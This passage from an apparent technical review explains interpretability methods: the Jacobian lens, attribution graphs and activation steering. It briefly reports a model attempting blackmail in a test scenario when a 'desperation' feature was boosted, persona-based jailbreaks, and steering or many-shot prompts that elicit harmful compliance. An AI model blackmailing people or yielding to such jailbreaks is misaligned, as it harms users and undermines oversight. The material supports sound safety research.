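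$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

On a single prompt, the derivatives mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how it is using the concept in that text. Averaging across prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives this more formally. In its model, the average favours directions whose effects are consistent across tokens and contexts and either grow through the layers or persist over later tokens. The average should also include later positions, since a concept may affect a word several tokens later.

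Computing the table takes one backward pass, the operation that computes derivatives during training, for each number in the final vector, and each pass covers all layers. A model with 1,024-number vectors therefore needs 1,024 passes per prompt, or about a million for the 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used. But a lens built from only 10 prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses. Once the table is built, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication.

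In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why derivatives work better here than a fitted prediction. If a model represents basketball at one layer, it will probably represent certain related concepts by the last layer, and a fitted map includes those in its output too. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in the basketball direction, which is too small to trigger the processing that produces those related concepts.

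### What the J-lens reads

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were active at a time between roughly layers 38 and 92. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random vectors explained. Before layer 38 the readings were mostly noise, and after layer 92 they mostly gave the next token.

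In between, the lens often picks up steps that the model never writes down. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, and at most depths it does worse than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to see the model's intermediate steps. On two-step questions, deleting the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

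### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues swap two concepts in an activation. They measure how much of each concept's J-lens vector the activation contains, then exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. With the "cat" and "happy" directions from the earlier example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) is 2 × cat + 1 × happy. Exchanging the amounts gives 1 × cat + 2 × happy, which is (2.2, 1.6).

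In one test, Claude received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps made the predicted new answer the model's top-ranked output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

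Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model computes the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The swaps also changed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed too, so the model was using its planned ending to choose the words leading up to it.

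Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows that a single swap can affect several kinds of question. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match China. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the lens, and swaps of number words worked especially poorly.

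J-lens vectors come from measuring effects on words, so it's unsurprising that editing them changes words. More demanding tests start with a concept vector built without the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was small, holding a median of 6–7% of the variation in the vectors for the first test below and typically 10–15% for the second.

| Test on Sonnet 4.5 | Swapping J-lens vectors | Swapping the J-space part | Swapping the remainder |
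|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model had silently chosen: new item in top five | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions: new answer ranked first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

Even the 28% rate depended mostly on the J-space. It fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed so that later layers could not restore the concept there.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they edited the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

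These results also show the lens's limits. When Claude continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke each line in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens unless a question required one. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language Claude named for a passage, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A concept's absence from the J-lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it, and a concept that does appear may not be one the task depends on.

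### Replications and a lens for early layers

Nanda and two colleagues built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They reproduced several findings, often in weaker form. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The lens also recovered English concepts behind foreign-language prompts and the intended words behind misspellings. The division into layers was less clean than in Claude.

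The two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may differ by little more than a general "capital city" direction. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks experimental error or a weaker model could be the cause.

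Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but he is not convinced of every detail about how that memory is organised. He expects the lens to miss important concepts and give many false positives, and he thinks its noise does more harm when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. He would use it to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour, then confirm them by other means. An advantage of the lens is that it needs little compute. His group built one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four prompts in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

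*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's next token, a test on which Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens does worst. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to dismiss. But the post didn't test whether the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

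The noise in early layers came partly from the lens itself, because errors build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. To reduce these errors, *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) treats the scale factor in normalisation as a constant during the backward pass and simplifies the nonlinear parts of each MLP. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens, compared with layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Deleting R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than deleting J-lens directions on nearly all the models, which is evidence that the early readings capture information the models use, as well as being easier to interpret.

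*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that the standard method fails on models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Measuring effects on a target state other than the final one restored useful readings.

### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can identify only concepts that a single token can name. When a model internally represents photosynthesis, the lens may return only "phot", and a reading of "black" could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding the vectors for the separate tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same sum.

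Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, Claude wrote short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 words but stopping before the word itself. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages to get $\mu_w$, then computed

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The vector $t_w$ distinguishes moments when the model is about to say the word from other moments. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model switched from "Russian" to "German" when the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky vector for the Beethoven one. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early, and someone must choose its vocabulary in advance.

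The other extension, the oracle lens, trains a model to propose phrases whose template-like vectors add up to the activation. This resembles a natural language autoencoder (NLA), but the part that turns phrases into vectors stays fixed during training, so the model is less likely to develop a private code. The oracle lens explained 31% of the variation in activations after rescaling, much less than an NLA typically does.

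*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids both the fixed vocabulary and the extra training. Its method, Concept Lens, takes tokens from a J-lens or R-lens reading as possible first words and has the model complete them, using the original prompt as context. It then inserts each candidate phrase into a fixed text that ends with an unrelated fact, "The capital of France is Paris." The model's activations on that last sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate. The candidate's final score depends on how well this vector matches the original activation, regardless of how likely the model was to propose the phrase.

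They tested it on 2,400 questions whose hidden intermediate concept spans several tokens, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the averages and ranges across the models.

| | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in top ten at some layer | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |
| Same, with the right concept added to the candidates | 80–99% | 82–96% | 68–81% |
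| Swap brings in the new answer and removes the old one from the top ten | 16–59% | 19–59% | 1–10% |

Most of the misses therefore come from failing to propose the right phrase. The template lens did badly mainly because its list contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. The missing concepts don't explain its poor swap results, because the researchers supplied the concepts for that test. Template swaps had worked much better in Claude.

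When a method completes phrases from the prompt, a good guess about the text could pass for a reading of the activation, as with verbalizers. Gong and colleagues checked for this by replacing only the activation and keeping the candidates fixed, and the ranking moved toward the new activation's concept. They acknowledge that a model might answer a question without representing the concept they expected, so some apparent misses may be correct. Setting up the Concept Lens on Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 GPU-hours with a J-lens already available. They estimate 20–30 GPU-hours plus $1,500–2,000 in fees for the template lens, and 2,000–4,000 GPU-hours for the oracle lens.

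### Building an attribution graph

A lens can list concepts such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", but it does not show which led to which. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in March 2025 to trace these connections on a single prompt. The best-known example uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

The first step is to build a replacement model. *WASD* (2026) describes this as a copy of the model in which more interpretable components, trained to approximate the original computation, replace some of the parts. Anthropic replaced the MLPs with transcoders, the SAE variant mentioned earlier. Transcoders make mistakes, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's back in as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors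 at their values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on the input of another is linear.

The graph's edges measure these linear effects. If the source feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and the target feature $t$ has encoder direction $e_t$, the edge between them has weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

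where $J_{s \to t}$ is the Jacobian between the two places in the frozen copy. Unlike the J-lens, this uses the derivatives for one prompt, without averaging. Some made-up numbers for a feature that promotes saying "Austin" illustrate the calculation:

| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Edge weight | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 30% |
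| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.6 | 15% |

A full graph has far too many nodes to read, so it must be pruned. Multiplying the shares along a path gives that path's contribution to the output. Suppose the "say Austin" feature supplies 60% of the input to the output token, and gets 5% of its own input from "Dallas" and 50% from "Texas". Suppose also that "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas". "Dallas" then contributes 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% by the direct route and 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% through "Texas". Pruning can remove the direct edge but should keep the "Dallas" feature. If $B$ is the matrix of all the shares, the sum $B + B^2 + B^3 + \dots$ gives the total contribution over paths of every length. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

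A researcher then groups features with related meanings, such as several about Texas, into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, one route runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and the two meet at "say Austin". The graph also contains a weaker route straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with direct association.

The graph describes the replacement model and could show a plausible route that the original model doesn't use, so the last step is to test it by editing the original. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

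### Unexplained computation and reading time

Error nodes mark computation that the features don't capture, and paths cannot be traced back beyond them. When Anthropic ran a replacement model without error nodes, it chose the same next token as the original model in only about half of cases. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter and still show only part of the computation.

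Reading an attribution graph took a few hours in 2025, even for prompts of a few dozen words. Much of that work is grouping features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to sort features into groups, called supernodes, based on their descriptions. On two-step questions about capitals, the model produced a supernode for the hidden intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and its groups scored as well as human-made ones on automatic measures of interpretability. The researchers then used the same method to annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another model select the ones worth examining by hand.

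The capitals test had a known answer, and a "Texas" group is easier to find when one expects it. The pipeline also relies on feature descriptions, so errors in them can carry over into its results, and a neat grouping doesn't show that the original model works that way. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of the graphs themselves. It also cites evidence that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits of SAE features. If that holds widely, researchers could trace circuits without first training a dictionary, though they would still have to label polysemantic neurons.

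## How steering vectors are built and applied

In many of the experiments above, researchers edited a model's activations to test an explanation. To control behaviour, they usually build a steering vector from examples of the behaviour and add the vector to the residual stream while the model generates its reply. The model's weights don't change, so a developer can strengthen, weaken or remove the effect from one reply to the next.

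### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The standard recipe comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). One of the behaviours they studied was sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them. They took questions with two possible answers, one sycophantic and one not, and made two prompts from each. One prompt ended with the letter of the sycophantic answer, and the other ended with the letter of the alternative. They ran both through the model and recorded the activation at the answer letter. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference over all $N$ questions:

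$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(p_i^+) - h_\ell(p_i^-)\big)$$

where $p_i^+$ is the sycophantic version of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ is the other version. Suppose a question about food gives the activations (5, 2) and (3, 1), and a question about politics gives (1, 7) and (−1, 8). The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average is (2, 0). Most of what made the two questions different has cancelled. The letters cancel too, provided the sycophantic answer is "A" about as often as "B". An earlier method used only one pair of prompts, which left much more noise in the vector.

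Panickssery and colleagues steered a model by adding a multiple of $d_\ell$ to the residual stream at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea if the multiplier was 2 and advised against it if the multiplier was −2. Building a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU.

Steering vectors can also be built from examples other than multiple-choice questions. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts that asked for a behaviour and five that asked for its opposite, then combined each with 20 questions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) built vectors for nouns by putting each noun into the same sentence, recording its activation, and subtracting the average over all the nouns. A vector's meaning depends on what the examples are compared with. A "joy" vector built against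 sad text contains whatever separates joy from sadness, while one built against random text also contains whatever separates emotional text from other text.

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how strongly the resulting vector produced the behaviour (r = −0.045). In their test of a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples kept improving as the steering strength increased, beyond the point where vectors built from fewer examples began to get worse.

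### Choosing a layer and a strength

Researchers usually find the best layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tested the vector at every layer on 50 questions they had not used to build it. The best was layer 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 model and usually layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. Wu and colleagues instead measured how much a vector for "Paris" raised the probability of words about Paris compared with words about Tokyo. In Qwen3 models, they found that the best layer was much later, about 80% of the way through. A layer that works for one model and purpose may be a bad choice for another.

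Strengths are even harder to carry over, because models differ in the length of their activations and of their steering vectors. Wu and colleagues correct for both with the formula

$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\hat{d}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the residual stream's activations at that layer before and after the edit, and $\|h\|$ is the Euclidean norm of $h$. The vector $\hat{d} = d/\|d\|$ is the steering vector $d$ rescaled to length one. The steering strength $c$ is expressed as a fraction of $\|h\|$.

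Suppose a raw steering vector has norm 16. Adding it with a multiplier of 1 displaces the activation by 20% in a model whose residual stream has norm 80, but by only 10% in a model whose residual stream has norm 160. Setting $c = 0.2$ instead displaces the activation by 20% in both models, because it adds a vector of norm 16 to the first and 32 to the second.

This problem occurs in Qwen3 models of different sizes, where the raw vectors that Wu and colleagues built had between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's norm, with no steady relation to model size. *Can LLMs Introspect?* rescaled its vectors to length one for every model except Gemma 3, whose activations have very large norms. The normalised formula makes displacements comparable but doesn't guarantee equal effects, because a model may be more sensitive to some directions than others. The norm can also be misleading when a few massive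 activations account for most of it.

The layer and strength together are called the operating point. Reporting the best of many combinations exaggerates the effect, so Wu and colleagues chose the operating point using some concepts and measured the effect on others.

### Why more strength eventually does less

As steering strength increases, the target behaviour usually becomes more common, peaks and then declines, forming an inverted U. Bas and Novak found this pattern in how strongly replies expressed a trait, while coherence and relevance to the question kept falling as strength increased. Wu and colleagues found it for single concepts. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports it for accuracy on reasoning questions, which rose with moderate steering and began to drop at the highest strength tested.

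Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this pattern with a simplified language model. In that model, adding a mean-difference vector at strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each next token $z$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

where $p_0(z)$ is the token's original probability. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of the token in the positive examples minus its average in the negative ones. Suppose the vector is for joy and the model has only three tokens, with $M$ equal to 0 for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "joy":

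| Strength α | "the" | "happy" | "joy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |
| 8 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "happy" rises at first, then falls as "joy", which has the highest $M$, becomes more likely. At strength 2 the model can still write a sentence, but at strength 8 it would repeat one word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the probabilities of individual tokens in real language models.

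The combined probability of the two joyful words never falls in this example, so the theory doesn't directly predict a decline in the behaviour. The behaviour more likely declines because a judge doesn't count a repeated word as a joyful reply, or because the most probable token becomes a punctuation mark, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues sometimes observed.

The same theory predicts that when the steering strength $\alpha$ is small, the model's average prediction error increases in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so halving $\alpha$ cuts the increase to about a quarter. It also predicts that the error levels off at very high strengths, because the steering vector is then much larger than the original activation. After normalisation, the final vector depends only on the steering direction, so the model gives the same output probabilities for every prompt.

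Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the steering strength at which the text breaks down, then searching lower strengths for the one that produces the strongest behaviour while keeping prediction error within a fixed limit. The strength at which the behaviour peaks varies between prompts, so no single strength is best for all of them.

### Removing, resetting or capping a direction

Simple addition moves every activation by the same amount, even if the behaviour is already strongly present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the steered model's behaviour therefore depends on the original activation as well as the strength setting. Other edits first measure the activation's component along the direction, $h \cdot \hat{d}$, then change only that component. The table shows what four edits do to two activations whose components along the direction are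 1 and 5.

| Edit | New activation | Component 1 becomes | Component 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | $h + 3\hat{d}$ | 4 | 8 |
| Remove | $h - (h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d}$ | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to 4 | $h - (h\cdot\hat{d})\,\hat{d} + 4\hat{d}$ | 4 | 4 |
| Keep at 4 or above | $h - \min(h\cdot\hat{d} - 4,\,0)\,\hat{d}$ | 4 | 5 |

Removing a direction suits a behaviour that the developer wants to switch off. It can fail if the model has another copy of the information or if a later layer adds the direction back. Setting the component along the direction to zero may also be wrong, because its average in activations without the behaviour may be well above or below zero. Setting the component to that measured average avoids this problem.

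Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use the last edit in the table, which they call activation capping, to keep chatbots in the assistant role. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 other roles, such as a pirate or a consultant, and also as the normal assistant. The assistant axis is the average activation for the normal assistant minus the average for the other roles. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about the models' nature.

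If an activation falls below a threshold $\tau$, capping moves it towards the assistant end until it reaches $\tau$. Otherwise, capping leaves it unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of responses, which was close to the normal assistant's average. Capping was useful only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

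### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, solve this with two vectors. The condition vector $c$ detects the kind of request, and the behaviour vector $v$ produces the refusal:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c\,h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

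Here $\mathrm{proj}_c\,h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and sim is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. This exceeds a threshold $\theta$ of 0.5, so the model would refuse. Once the condition holds, the steering stays on for the rest of the reply.

Lee and colleagues built their condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless instructions. They averaged the activations over each whole prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They then searched over layers and thresholds for the settings that best separated the two groups. Developers can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content. They can also reverse a condition, so that a legal assistant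 refuses everything except legal questions. Errors in detecting a condition can leave a harmful request unsteered or cause a needless refusal.

### Boosting a sparse autoencoder feature

An SAE provides ready-made directions, so the researcher doesn't need contrasting prompts. One option is to add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction $w_i$. Another is to clamp the feature, which means forcing its strength from its current value $f_i$ to a chosen value $t$:

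$$h' = h + (t - f_i)\,w_i$$

If a feature has strength 2 and the researcher clamps it at 10, the edit adds eight times the feature's decoder direction to the activation. Adding only this change keeps the parts of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge chatbot boosted a feature in roughly this way.

The researcher still has to choose a feature. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes two ways of choosing one in its comparison of steering methods. One takes the feature associated with the concept, and the other takes the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Both select a feature by what activates it, not by its effect on the output.

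### Training a vector for its effect

A mean-difference vector describes how two sets of activations differ, but it is not optimised for its effect on the output. In a learned intervention, the researcher optimises the vector for this effect by freezing the model's weights, adding an arbitrary initial vector to the activations, and adjusting that vector by gradient descent until the steered model assigns a high probability to example replies that show the behaviour.

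RePS uses preference training on pairs of replies to the same request, only one of which shows the behaviour. It adjusts the intervention to make that reply more likely relative to the other. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a family of methods that learn edits to a model's activations. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. LoReFT edits the activation within a small learned subspace, so the change can depend on what the activation already contains.

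Yang and colleagues also cover methods that change the form of the edit. Spherical steering rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length. PSR learns a gate that sets the strength separately for each token. ODESteer takes several small steps and recalculates the direction after each one. No method they tested had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having greater side effects.

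Most trained vectors need new data and new training for each behaviour. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a second network to generate the vectors. This network takes an instruction $s$, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and produces a vector $H(s, x)$ to add while the steered model processes the user's prompt $x$. It starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed. At each layer it can also attend to the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, and a final MLP converts its last activation into the vector.

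Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on about 16,000 instructions, using example replies to adjust the second network while keeping the steered model frozen. On instructions outside the training set, the full version scored 0.93 out of 2 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.63 for a version without access to the user's prompt. The best vector for an instruction therefore seems to depend on the prompt as well, which puts any method that uses one fixed vector at a disadvantage.

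### How a vector reaches the output

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces refusal vectors through three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A steering vector could change which earlier tokens an attention block reads from or what the block copies from them. Cheng and colleagues froze each part in turn at its unsteered values. Freezing the choice of tokens reduced the steering effect by 9% on average, while freezing the copied content reduced it by 64%. Removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced the effect by 45%.

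The copying step can also make a vector easier to interpret. For one trained vector in Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens returned only meaningless fragments. After Cheng and colleagues passed the vector through one attention head's copying matrix, the lens returned words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding".

In the two models where Cheng and colleagues compared methods, mean-difference and trained vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but they acted through largely the same connections. At least about 90% of the connections in the smaller of any two circuits also appeared in the larger, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Very different vectors can therefore have similar effects through similar mechanisms, so the exact direction of a successful vector is weak evidence about how the model stores the concept. The study covered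 only refusal, which is unusually easy to steer.

### Equal-length controls on Llama and Qwen

A successful steering vector might recreate the activation a model has when it performs the behaviour without steering. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on English-to-Spanish translation in Llama and present-to-past tense conversion in Qwen. A normal prompt contained ten correct examples and a query. A shuffled prompt contained the same words, but with the answers assigned to the wrong examples. They built the steering vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on normal prompts, then used it to try to make the model do the task despite a shuffled prompt.

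The reference edit replaces the last token's activation with the one from the normal prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows the effects of other edits, made at the chosen layer only, as percentages of the reference edit's effect.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the activation with the one from the normal prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
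| Add the steering vector at its working size | 54% | 82% |
| Add other directions of that same size | 61–67% for three structured directions, 18% for a random one | −32% to 9% for all four |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the normal and shuffled prompts. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural activation had almost no effect at this layer, so the vectors must have worked by some means other than recreating it.

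The equal-length controls show whether the vector's direction mattered or any vector that long would have worked. In Llama, only the translation vector worked, so its direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, including the vector for a different task. Without these controls, the Qwen result would have looked like evidence of a "past tense" direction.

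Shih and colleagues then added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later. This eliminated the task-specific effect, so the models had not turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task within those few layers. The researchers tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and edited only the last token. The models may represent the task across several layers or tokens.

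Some edits change a value that the model uses later. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the state after each one. They then slightly edited the activation at one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

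### Predicting which features will steer

Two features can respond to the same texts but have very different effects on a model's output. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic gave an example in May 2026. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two similar-looking features for "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

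The features' connections to later features explained the difference. The first feature fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second fed into features for colour codes used in web design. When the question was about the code for green, suppressing the second feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The researchers ranked the connections by their weight and by how often the connected features were active together, so that the ranking reflected effects on ordinary text.

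They then made ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
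| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions based on activating texts alone were barely better than guessing. Using connections improved the predictions, but they remained poor, and ten groups are too few to measure the gain precisely. The researchers also examined several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it, and it was also the only one that made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario when they boosted it.

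### Activations that no prompt can produce

Steering can make a model do something it normally refuses to do. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost certainly no prompt could put the model in the same internal state. A function is surjective if it can produce every possible output, and the function from prompts to activations is not. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so it can process only finitely many prompts. The activations these prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of them for a prompt to reproduce it.

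The proof must also account for the possibility that the steering vector, which comes from the model itself, is aligned with those points. For any two prompts, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Even a vector designed to match a natural activation at one token would almost certainly fail to match at the next.

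This theorem concerns only exact matches, a requirement so strict that even adding a tiny random vector with no visible effect would produce an activation that no prompt can reach. The distance between steered and natural activations matters more, but the theorem doesn't address it. The theorem also assumes perfectly precise numbers, while real models use rounded ones.

Mishra and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every vocabulary token at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The natural activations closest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original prompt, which suggests that steering had moved the activations away from that prompt's without bringing them near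 another's.

They also put up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests into the prompt. With enough examples, Llama-3.2-1B often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. A prompt can therefore produce the same kind of behaviour as steering through a different internal state. A successful steering experiment shows that editing a model's activations can produce a behaviour, but researchers have to test separately whether users can produce it with a prompt.

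## How well steering works, and what else it changes

Researchers had no common benchmark for comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning until *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced one. Prompting performed best on it.

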